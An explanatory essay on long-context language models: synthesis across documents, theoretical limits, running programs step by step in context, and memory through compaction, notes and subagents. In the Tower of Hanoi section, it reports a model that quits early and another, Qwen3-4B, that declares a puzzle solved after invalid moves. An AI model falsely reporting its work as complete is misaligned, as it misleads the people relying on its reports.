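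When the model had nothing else, the explanations doubled its score for translating into Kalamang. But most of what they contributed was already in the examples, which made up less than a fifth of the book. The experiment used one inexpensive model from 2024 and 100 test sentences, and no Kalamang speaker judged the results. A current model that reasons at length might apply the rules better. The original demonstration had similar weaknesses. It tested only 50 short sentences in each direction, and the human judge also rated their own translations.

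### How much information can cross a line

There may be a more general reason why models find some questions hard even when they can locate every fact. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, imagine a line drawn anywhere through the input. A language model processes everything before the line without knowing what comes after it. The later part can then get information about the earlier part in two ways, from a summary prepared in advance or by looking up individual tokens. In their simplified model, called a bounded attention prefix oracle or BAPO, the summary has at most a bits and the later part can look up at most b tokens. The output is

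h(f(prefix), G, suffix, k),

where f produces the summary, G is the set of tokens looked up, k is the position of the line, and h can be any function at all. This output has to be correct for every input and every position of the line. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length. Otherwise it is BAPO-hard.

Looking up one fact is easy because it takes one token and no summary, but deciding whether most hotel reviews are positive is hard. Suppose a model must summarise the first ten reviews in 3 bits before reading on. There are eleven possible counts of positive reviews, from 0 to 10, but a 3-bit summary has only eight possible values, so at least two counts must share a summary. If 4 and 5 share one, and the only remaining review is positive, the total is either 5 of 11 or 6 of 11. The correct answers differ, but the model can't tell the two cases apart,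 and looking up a few reviews doesn't reveal the count either. In general, the summary needs about log₂ n bits for n reviews.

| Problem | Example with documents | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Index | What is the notice period in clause 14? | Easy |
| Majority | Are most of the reviews positive? | Hard |
| Reachability | Does one firm own another through a chain of firms? | Hard |
| Match3 | Do any two earlier entries cancel out the last one? | Hard |
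| Unique | Which supplier appears exactly once? | Hard with many suppliers |
| Set difference | Which item is in the draft but not the final contract? | Hard with many items |

Even for a million reviews, log₂ n is only 20 bits, which is tiny compared with the thousands of numbers a model computes for each token. Earlier theory had also shown that majority should be trivial for a transformer. Schnabel and colleagues accept this, but hypothesise that trained models accurately pass on much less information than their design would allow, and they don't know why.

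They tested it on versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that answered without reasoning first. Most did well on the easy problems at every length, but with 200 items, none did better than guessing on the hard ones. The same pattern appeared with real hotel reviews, where models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at judging whether most were positive.

Written reasoning removes the limit because a model can keep a running count and update it after each review, so each step needs little information from before the line. This requires more output. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that for majority, match3 and reachability, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on all three tasks with reasoning, and its token use grew roughly linearly, but without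 reasoning its accuracy soon fell to chance.

The largest inputs in that experiment had only about 100 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 reasoning tokens on majority and match3 at that size, or 80 to 90 per item. At the same rate, 10,000 reviews would need more than 800,000 reasoning tokens, several times the 128,000 that a Claude model can write in one reply. At two tokens per review, the reasoning would fit easily. Some hard problems also need far fewer tokens. To follow a chain of references, say from a contract to an annex to a technical standard, a model needs about one reasoning token per link, however long the documents are. The proofs also concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas a hotel manager may be satisfied with a good estimate.

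### Reading everything or searching first

The usual alternative to a full reading is retrieval. Software searches the documents for passages that seem relevant to the question and gives the model only those. This reduces cost and removes distracting text, but the model can't use anything the search misses.

In the Kalamang experiment, the small selection of examples, less than 1% of the text, scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and 1 point lower for translation into English. The examples were presumably chosen for each sentence, since a handful of arbitrary ones would be unlikely to beat the full set. Translation suits retrieval well because examples that share words with the sentence being translated are usually the useful ones.

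Roig tested only full reading, but those results give a rough idea of how reliable retrieval would have to be to do better. Suppose retrieval could cut a collection from 200,000 tokens to 32,000, and Qwen3 Coder 480B then answered as accurately as it normally does at the shorter length. For single-document questions, retrieval would be more accurate than full reading if it found the right document at least 88% of the time (82 ÷ 93). If misses are independent, it would have to find each document 92% of the time for a question that combines five documents, and 98% of the time for one that combines twenty. This estimate somewhat favours retrieval, because questions about a small collection involve fewer documents.

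Search engines can reach such rates when the question shares distinctive words with the passages. In the flood example, a search for "damaged homes" would probably find the council's figure but could easily miss the insurers' footnote about second claims. That footnote becomes relevant only after someone notices that the totals differ, and a model with all three reports in context can at least look back at it. Retrieval also doesn't reduce the reading needed when every document counts, as in a yearly total, or when the question is whether anything is missing. A full reading is also unreliable when facts are missing, because Roig's models often invented them.

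Many systems now combine search with reading whole documents. An agent can search, read the documents it finds in full, and search again for anything missing, or it can write code that goes through every file. For a question about hundreds of documents, this is often more practical than reading them all at once.

### From 100,000 to 10 million tokens

The documents in AA-LCR average 12,700 tokens, which gives a sense of what each tenfold step would add.

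| Length of one reading | Documents | Pairs of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 8 | 28 |
| 1 million tokens | 79 | 3,100 |
| 10 million tokens | 785 | 308,000 |

There is good evidence that the best models can combine facts from a handful of real documents totalling 100,000 tokens when the question has one checkable answer. They do so more accurately than AA-LCR's human testers did on their first attempt. The GDP.pdf scores are a reason for caution about longer work, such as a full contract review, where one omission can spoil the result.

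A million tokens would hold about fifteen years of one company's quarterly reports. The evidence for synthesis at this length is mixed. In ATLAS, the test of eight abilities, most models' scores fell considerably by 1 million tokens, and the models Roig tested were already losing accuracy quickly at 200,000. But Google reported a high score for Gemini 4 Neon at up to 1 million tokens on GraphWalks, a task closely related to reachability, one of the hard problems above. The newest models may therefore be able to connect facts across a full window when the facts all have the same simple form. Nobody has shown that they can do so across fifteen years of reports in which the company changes its accounting rules twice.

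With a 10-million-token context, a model could read most of the files in a large lawsuit at once. Few models accept that much text, and the published scores for inputs of several million tokens are mostly the makers' own results on synthetic tests, so the evidence doesn't yet show that models can synthesise documents at this length. Such evidence would also be hard to get. AA-LCR's testers got about half the questions wrong at first with eight documents to consult, and no one could check an answer against 785 documents in the same way. Generating the documents from a database, as Roig did, solves this problem at any length, but only for artificial documents.

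## Running programs inside the context

A language model can carry out a long calculation by writing each intermediate result into its context and reading it back for the next step, using the context like a computer's memory. The model writes most of this text itself, unlike when it reads documents, and one wrong token can spoil everything that follows.

### A loop written out as text

Consider a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 3. It starts with i = 1 and s = 0. As long as i is at most 3, it adds i to s and then raises i by 1. A model can run this loop by writing one line for each state:

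```
i=1 s=0;
i=2 s=1;
i=3 s=3;
i=4 s=6;
done 6
```

If every symbol is one token, a line takes seven tokens. Once the first two lines are in the context, the model produces the third like this:

| Token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| i | The last i is 2, which is at most 3, so the loop continues |
| = | The format of the earlier lines |
| 3 | The last i (2) plus 1 |
| s | The format |
| = | The format |
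| 3 | The last s (1) plus the last i (2) |
| ; | The format |

After the fourth line, the check fails because 4 is greater than 3, so the model writes "done" instead of "i". The model carries out the program's branch by choosing between these two tokens.

An ordinary computer overwrites the old values of i and s. A model can only add text, so it has to find the latest of many lines that look almost the same. Models had trouble with this kind of lookup in the tests with similar passages. Repeating the full state on every line keeps the right value close by but uses many tokens. Writing only the values that change uses fewer, but the current value of a variable that rarely changes may then be hundreds of thousands of tokens back.

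### What written steps add in theory

A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A model with 60 layers can't do a thousand operations that each depend on the one before while producing one token, unless a shortcut lets it do many of them in parallel. Theorists place the problems that transformers can solve when they answer immediately in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. This class includes taking a majority vote, but most theorists believe it excludes some step-by-step tasks, such as tracking a machine that changes its state with each symbol it reads.

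Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes when a model may write t intermediate tokens before it answers an input of length n. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. A transformer can match a Turing machine step for step, and a Turing machine needs at most roughly t² steps to solve any problem in CoT(t).

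| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Decide whether a one-way network leads from one point to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proofs use the text to store a Turing machine, which has a current state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the generated tokens record the state and the tape, and that adding up all earlier head movements gives the head's current position. Attention then has to find the symbol the machine last wrote there.

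That lookup needs a trick because attention computes averages. At token i, the model has the position x only as x/i, so the same place on the tape is represented by a different number at each token. Merrill and Sabharwal have the model form the pair (x/i, 1/i) and scale it to a fixed length. This scaling cancels the division by i, so two scaled pairs are equal exactly when their positions are equal.

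Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) had already shown, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, that a transformer can simulate any computer without external memory, given unlimited steps and arbitrarily precise numbers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a later proof by Li and colleagues that, even with finite precision, a transformer with few layers can solve serial problems by writing out steps, where it would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

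Real models break several of the assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the run's length. Numbering a million positions takes 20 binary digits, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only 8 significant ones and can't represent every whole number above 256. Real models can spread a position over many numbers, which helps, but each number is still imprecise. The proofs also use an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives zero to the rest, and a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual. The weights are also chosen by hand, so the proofs show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

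### How many steps fit, and how many go right

If each step takes 20 tokens, a window of 1 million tokens holds 50,000 steps. A single reply can hold fewer. For example, a Claude model limited to 128,000 output tokens per reply can fit 6,400 steps.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets N steps right with probability pᴺ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H that a model completes with success rate s:

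H = ln s ÷ ln p.

For a 50% chance of 50,000 correct steps, the error rate has to be below ln 2 ÷ 50,000, or about one in 72,000.

| Window (tokens) | Steps | Tolerable errors for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 470,000 |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 4.7 million |

A tenfold longer window therefore needs a tenfold lower error rate before the model can fill it with a correct run. Sinha and colleagues emphasise how much a small gain in accuracy can lengthen the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a tiny gain on a benchmark of short questions, but it doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Task length can thus grow at a steady exponential rate even as gains in accuracy shrink.

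How much a longer window helps also depends on the program. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input size, a window ten times longer can handle an input ten times larger. If the number of steps grows with the square of the input size, as in the fourth row of the theory table, the input can be only 3.2 times larger. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disc doubles the number of moves, 50,000 steps are enough for 15 discs and 500,000 for 18.

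A model that can catch its errors can be much less accurate at each step. Suppose a model makes one error in 1,000 steps, so it has practically no chance of finishing 50,000 steps without one. If it can check its work every 100 steps and redo any faulty stretch, 90% of the stretches succeed at the first attempt and the whole run takes only about 11% more steps. But the check has to be very good. If it misses 1% of the faulty stretches, the chance of a correct final result drops to about 59%. Some results, such as a completed Sudoku, are easy to check, but the only general way to check a running total is to add the numbers up again.

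### Learning to execute code

Researchers have trained neural networks to simulate programs since at least 2014, at first with specially designed networks. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Nye and colleagues trained transformers in 2021 to predict the intermediate states of Python functions and the order in which their lines run. They called the written intermediate steps a scratchpad. Benchmarks such as CRUXEval later tested whether general language models could predict what a short Python function returns.

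More recent "code world models" write out the values of all variables after every command. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found two main weaknesses. Programs with a long history used up the token budget, and errors were concentrated in variables that hold text. Rahmani attributes the text errors to tokenization, which hides individual characters from the model.

Rahmani also tested long runs with a task in which the model tracks the order of items through a series of rearrangements. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, mostly because the model wrote the wrong command. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, a transformer tracked the state accurately over long runs. This is encouraging for internal execution because the trouble lies more in choosing the operation, which training might improve, than in remembering the result.

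Other researchers reduce the number of tokens per step. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* trains models to respond to a debugger's commands, so a model can predict the program's state at a chosen breakpoint. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) translates recorded runs into ordinary language, which can describe a long loop as "reverses the string" without listing each character. But a model that summarises a loop may describe what the programmer intended and miss what the code does.

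### A running sum over thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep working on a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that maps many five-letter English words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce that result, but Qwen3-32B's error rate on the first step was far lower.

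To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. When all of these answers were correct, the largest models were nearly perfect even at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict text, since after many mistakes another mistake is the more likely continuation. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect.

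Self-conditioning means errors aren't independent, so the formula is too optimistic for models that have it. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a model that reasons may notice and correct a mistake.

The researchers then put many words into a single turn and searched for the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could add up no more than six. Its reasoning version, R1, could add up over 100. The last column below applies the formula to the results.

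| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 would need to be about seven times as reliable to have an even chance of completing 50,000 steps without an error. These models are more than a year old, so the best current ones may do much better. The task is also easier than running most programs, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, which it can't do when each step depends on the last.

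### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to zero when puzzles got large enough. The best-known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without a larger disc ever lying on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all.

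*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test design caused the collapse. In one replication, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." An automatic grader would mark that as a failure. At 10 tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, more than most models can write in one reply.

Output limits can't explain everything. At the same rate, 10 discs take only about 10,000 tokens. The critics had assumed a format in which the model repeats all earlier moves at each step, which would take about 5 million tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so the paper concluded that token limits were not the main problem. This rules out answers cut off by the software,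 but a model may still have stopped early on its own, as the one in the quotation did.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had the model solve the puzzle in stages, which kept each answer short. The model still failed once the puzzle was hard enough, often in the first stages. Its token use per request rose with difficulty up to that point and then dropped.

*BeyondBench* (2025) records one kind of failure, in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. It was right up to move 22, then put disc 5 on top of a smaller one. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps and, without having hit an output limit, output at move 63 that all the discs had arrived.

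Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result as a failure of execution. The models evidently had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. I find this reading the most convincing for puzzles whose solutions fit in the output. With an error rate of one in 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect list is 36% for 10 discs and under 2% for 12. Success would therefore drop steeply as puzzles grow, even if the model handled every move equally well. The result still matters to anyone who wants models to run long programs, whatever it implies about their ability to reason.

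### Computers built into the weights

An engineer can avoid most execution errors by choosing a transformer's weights directly. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer built this way, which runs simple programs when its output is fed back in as input. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory.

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps (*Field Notes*, 2026). *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C programs can be translated into. The model writes the result of each instruction as text. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3 as four bytes and a marker that updates the stack, does the same for 5, and then writes 8. Each instruction takes at most five tokens,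 so 1 million tokens would hold at least 200,000 instructions.

In an ordinary transformer, each new token would take longer as this record grew. Percepta gives every attention head keys of only two numbers. A value stored at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup at address i uses the query (i, 1). The match score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. Because the keys are points in a plane, finding the best match means finding the point farthest in a given direction. A suitable data structure does this in a number of operations that grows with the logarithm of the record's length, on the order of 20 for a million entries.

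This lookup needs high precision because the scores for the correct address and its neighbour are about i² but differ by only 1. At address 1 million, telling them apart takes about 40 binary digits, far more than a 16-bit number has.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the independent developer @austegard.com set out to check the claims and accepted the central one. But the published design, which has seven layers and represents each token with only 36 numbers, executes programs and can't hold a conversation. The company suggests pairing a fast executor like this with a general model but has not shown that combination.

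In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) makes the same distinction and inserts hand-calculated circuits into two language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits, though the factors in multiplication are smaller. On 1,200 problems, the circuits were 99.17% accurate in Granite and 100% accurate in Qwen. Training the same models on 12,800 worked examples resulted in accuracies of only 42% for Granite and 62% for Qwen.

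Granite's ten errors disappeared when the circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic, so they probably came from rounding. These circuits work within a single pass, so they leave no written record and can't run a loop of unknown length. The study is a preprint by one researcher. If others confirm it, such circuits could make individual steps nearly perfect, but the model would still have to write down the results and choose the next operation.

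### Handing the work to an interpreter

The usual, much simpler solution is for the model to write a program, which ordinary software runs before the result goes back into the context. A cheap computer can run 50,000 passes of a simple loop in a fraction of a second, practically without error. A model generating 35 tokens per second would take nearly eight hours to write out the same steps. Percepta's executor runs at least 6,000 instructions per second, compared with billions for an ordinary processor.

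*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the same idea to long texts. The user's input goes into a variable in a Python session, and the model sees only the input's length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it up and calls a language model on the pieces. Only a short excerpt of what the code prints goes back into the main context. The model can return a variable as its final answer, so the answer can be longer than the model's output limit.

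The tests compared several ways of using GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. The recursive systems used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Questions on code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLong (131,000) | OOLong-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
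| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the two longest tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the context. Once OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could read the input from a file, it did slightly better on these tasks than the one-level recursive system. Recursion helped most on OOLong-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries. A program can have a model label 1,000 entries one at a time and then compare all 499,500 pairs in code. Direct reading failed on this task at only 32,000 tokens, so a longer window wouldn't have helped.

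The research task cost $0.99 per question on average with one level of recursion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that feeding the same documents to GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, if the model could accept them. Costs varied widely because some runs went wrong and made many calls. The method also requires a model that writes good code. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and more levels of recursion didn't improve its score on the pairs test. That test had only 20 questions, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

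Access to an interpreter can improve results in some subjects and worsen them in others. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive system raised GPT-5.2's score from 37% to 93% in chess and from 54% to 87% in logic, but lowered it from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. Hints on how to break up the problems raised the mathematics and computer science scores to slightly above their original levels. A model evidently has to recognise which parts of a problem should be solved with code.

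*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same name for a different design, in which the model does the work in text but opens a fresh context for each subproblem. Only the answer returns to the parent context. If a run of 50,000 steps splits into 500 independent parts of 100 steps each, each part needs at most about 2,000 tokens for its steps, and the parent context needs room only for 500 short answers. A model with a window of 100,000 tokens could then complete a run that would otherwise fill a million. Errors still accumulate across the parts, and the parent context no longer contains the steps that would show how a part went wrong.

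### Where internal execution is still useful

Programmers often have to work out what code will do without running it. The code may be unfinished, depend on a database they can't access, or be too dangerous to run. A model that can simulate a program's execution can also look for mistakes in its code while still writing it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* trains models to predict outputs for this reason. These simulations are usually short or can skip most of the steps, so they need accuracy more than a longer context window.

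An interpreter also helps little when nobody can write down the rule for a step. Deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint takes one judgement, but finding when the tone changed over a year of letters takes thousands, and each may depend on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues note that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a tool. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) is an attempt to make such judgements behave more like software. It compiles a description of a fuzzy function once into a small file, which a fixed model with 0.6 billion parameters then runs on a laptop. On the paper's own benchmark, this setup matched a model with 32 billion parameters while using about a fiftieth of the memory.

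Code can still do the counting and sorting around these judgements, as in the recursive systems, but it can't check them, so the model's errors still add up across every judgement it makes. If each of 5,000 letters needs a judgement and one in 1,000 is wrong, about five letters will be misfiled. That hardly affects a chart of complaints by month, but it matters a great deal if one of the five contained a legal deadline.

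## Longer memory for long tasks: full histories against summaries

People get better at a job partly because they remember their earlier work. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can build on past work only if some record of that work is in its context. In 2025 Epoch AI described what might change if models could hold months of experience in context, which would require context windows up to 10,000 times longer than those now on sale. Agents already complete tasks too long for their context windows by summarising, taking notes and delegating.

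### How much work fits into a window

Epoch AI imagines a model that watches a screen at two frames per second. At 250 tokens per frame, a second takes 500 tokens, so

hours of screen work = window ÷ (500 × 3,600).

A window of 1 million tokens holds 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. A window of 10 million holds 5.6 hours, and one of 10 billion holds 231 days of 24 hours each. That would cover almost three years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

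The estimate for text and speech is far smaller. A person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, processes about 90,000 tokens a day. Epoch AI rounds this up to 100,000 and multiplies by 360 days, which gives roughly 35 million tokens a year. With 250 working days and no rounding, the total is 23 million.

| Record of one working year | Tokens | Tenfold steps above 1 million |
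|---|---|---|
| Two frames per second, 1,000 tokens each | 14 billion | 4.2 |
| Two frames per second, 250 tokens each | 3.6 billion | 3.6 |
| One frame every ten seconds, 250 tokens each | 180 million | 2.3 |
| Text and speech | 23 million | 1.4 |

The assumed 250 tokens per frame is probably too few for a screen full of small print, since a page of prose takes 330 to 670 tokens as text. The assumed rate of two frames per second is high for office work, where the screen often stays the same for minutes. Two-thirds of the text estimate consists of thoughts, which nobody writes down, so a real archive of emails, documents and meeting transcripts would be smaller and would lack much of the reasoning behind people's decisions.

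How many tenfold steps are needed therefore depends mostly on what a model has to keep. One or two would be enough for text, but for video the context window would have to grow about as much as training compute did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### The case for learning inside the context

Supporters of huge contexts can point out that they require no new way of learning. Models already learn from their context when they classify new items after seeing labelled ones or translate Kalamang after reading example sentences. Reasoning models also correct some of their own mistakes as they work. Suppose an agent finds out on Monday that a company's server rejects uploads after 6 p.m. If Monday's work is still in its context on Thursday, the agent can plan around the problem without any change to its weights.

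Epoch AI suggests that models could also use idle time to improve this record. Overnight, an agent could reread the day's work, connect it with work from earlier weeks and write a better organised version. Reinforcement learning could train it to write versions that help with later tasks. These versions might be far more useful per token than a raw log.

Some forecasters also point to the growth in hardware memory. An eight-chip Nvidia server of the previous generation had about 1 terabyte of fast memory, and the weights of a model like Kimi K2.6 would fill half of it. At Kimi's 35 kilobytes per token, a year of text and speech, by Epoch AI's estimate, needs another 1.2 terabytes, which doesn't fit. A GB200 rack, with 13.4 terabytes, has room for ten such years. One generation of hardware thus made contexts that were infeasible in 2024 possible in principle soon afterwards. If reinforcement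 learning can then teach models to use contexts of tens of millions of tokens, long memory might arrive without a breakthrough in algorithms.

The hardware argument shows only that the tokens would fit. Using them would still be expensive, since rereading 35 million cached tokens at Claude Opus 5's price costs $17.50 per step. Accuracy is more uncertain, because most models in the ATLAS tests had become much less accurate by 1 million tokens. People also retain mainly skills from their experience, not the exact details. An engineer who read a textbook last year has forgotten nearly all its sentences but can still solve the problems. A model with a long context keeps the sentences but has to extract the skill from them again each time.

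Much of what an experienced worker knows is never recorded. A screen recording shows that a buyer picked the more expensive of two suppliers, but not the phone call in which a colleague warned her about the cheaper one. Epoch AI accepts that text summaries lose a lot of this tacit knowledge. It suggests storing experience as a learned KV cache, which consists of keys and values optimised directly by training rather than computed from real text. That might preserve more of what a recording contains, but it can't recover an unrecorded phone call. Companies would also have to digitise far more of their work and share it with the model.

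### Longer attempts in reinforcement learning

Epoch AI also argues that longer windows help with reinforcement learning. They let a model make longer attempts at each training task, and they help with checking long answers and generating practice tasks, both of which can take a lot of reasoning.

Long attempts matter most where feedback is rare. A researcher may need months to find out whether a line of work was worth pursuing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

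1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a developer needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one success to learn from. If inference on long contexts were cheap, developers could afford to run that many long attempts.

Time is the harder constraint. At 35 tokens per second, a model takes more than three days to write 10 million tokens. Epoch AI quotes Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, as saying that research becomes much harder when a model takes three hours to respond. Researchers can run many experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one set to choose the next. They can run eight sets a day if each takes three hours, but only twelve a year if each takes a month. Brown considers this perhaps the best argument that advanced AI will take a long time to develop.

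Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so training on work that takes people a month needn't mean waiting a month. This speed helps with programming, but not with tasks where the agent has to wait for customers, laboratory results or another model's training run.

### Compaction step by step

Long attempts don't require an equally long window if the agent can shorten its history on the way. *Slipstream* (2026) calls compaction the dominant approach in recent agent software. The usual procedure, which *CompactionRL* (2026) also builds into training, has four steps:

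1. The software counts the tokens in the context and waits until the remaining space falls below a threshold.
2. It adds an instruction asking the model to summarise whatever it needs to carry on.
3. It builds a new context from the original instructions, the summary and the last few messages.
4. The agent continues until the context fills up again.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the recurring part of the process. If Hₜ is the history since the last compaction and Mₜ₋₁ the previous summary, then

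Mₜ = summary of (Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ).

Afterwards, the summary Mₜ is the agent's only record of the history Hₜ and the input to the next summary, so no later summary can restore a detail that Mₜ omits.

OpenAI's Codex compacts its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens by default. Suppose 22,000 tokens remain after each compaction, so that 250,000 new ones fit before the next. A job that produces 10 million tokens then needs 39 compactions. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular detail, a detail from the start of the job has a 45% chance of surviving to the end. With a window of 1 million tokens, the same job needs only ten compactions, and the chance rises to 82%. An agent that compacts can therefore still gain from a larger window.

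The gain disappears if the model summarises a longer history less reliably. In this example, that happens once the probability per summary falls from 98% to about 92%. There is some reason to worry about this, since *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the full history and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

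Developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. According to *Slipstream*, Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. These thresholds are at most a tenth of the million tokens that Epoch AI says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports by default with all Claude 5 models.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) lists further weaknesses of summaries. An agent can't detect an error in a summary from the summary alone, and the error appears in the middle of a task, when little space is left to correct it. Summarizing also takes an extra model call, which costs money and makes the user wait. The paper's alternative is to delete parts of the history in a fixed order, starting with whatever the agent can most easily get back. For instance, a file's contents can go early because the agent can open the file again.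 The paper claims that this lets an agent run indefinitely without losing coherence. That seems too strong, since the scheme deletes whole episodes as a last resort.

Training can improve summaries too. *CompactionRL* gives every part of an attempt, including the summaries, the same reward, based on whether the task succeeded. A model can then be trained on tasks longer than its window, which weakens the argument that longer training runs need longer windows. However, it is hard to tell which summary deserves the credit. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and often on further compactions. If a later mistake makes the task fail, a good summary gets the same low reward as a bad one.

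### Notes, subagents and changed weights

An agent can also keep notes in files. It writes down facts that seem important, and software or the agent itself loads the file later. Notes survive the end of a session and can be as long as the disk allows. Unlike a summary, they aren't repeatedly rewritten, so at the thousandth step the agent can still use the exact account number from the first. But the agent has to recognise which facts will matter and look at the file again. In a simulated business described below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself long daily summaries and never retrieved any of them.

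Subagents spread the reading over several contexts, much as recursive language models do. Each is a copy of the model that starts with an empty context and returns only a report. If each subagent reads 200,000 tokens and returns 1,000, then 500 of them can read 100 million tokens and add only 500,000 to the main agent's context. This works well for tasks that divide cleanly, such as checking 500 contracts for the same clause, but less well for debugging, because the reason a repair failed may lie in a detail that the subagent left out of its report.

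The last alternative is to update the weights while the model is in use. A developer would collect records of recent work, select the useful ones, train the model on them and serve the new version. Usually the developer would train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. An adapter with 100 million parameters takes up 200 megabytes, compared with 1.2 terabytes for a year of text in Kimi's cache. The model also doesn't have to reread anything. Of the alternatives, this is the most similar to how people retain a skill without remembering the words they learned it from.

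Training the model on new material also creates problems that the other methods avoid. It can damage older abilities, and a wrong fact in the weights is much harder to find and delete than a wrong line in a file. Every customer would need a separate adapter, and safety tests of the original model might not apply to the changed version.

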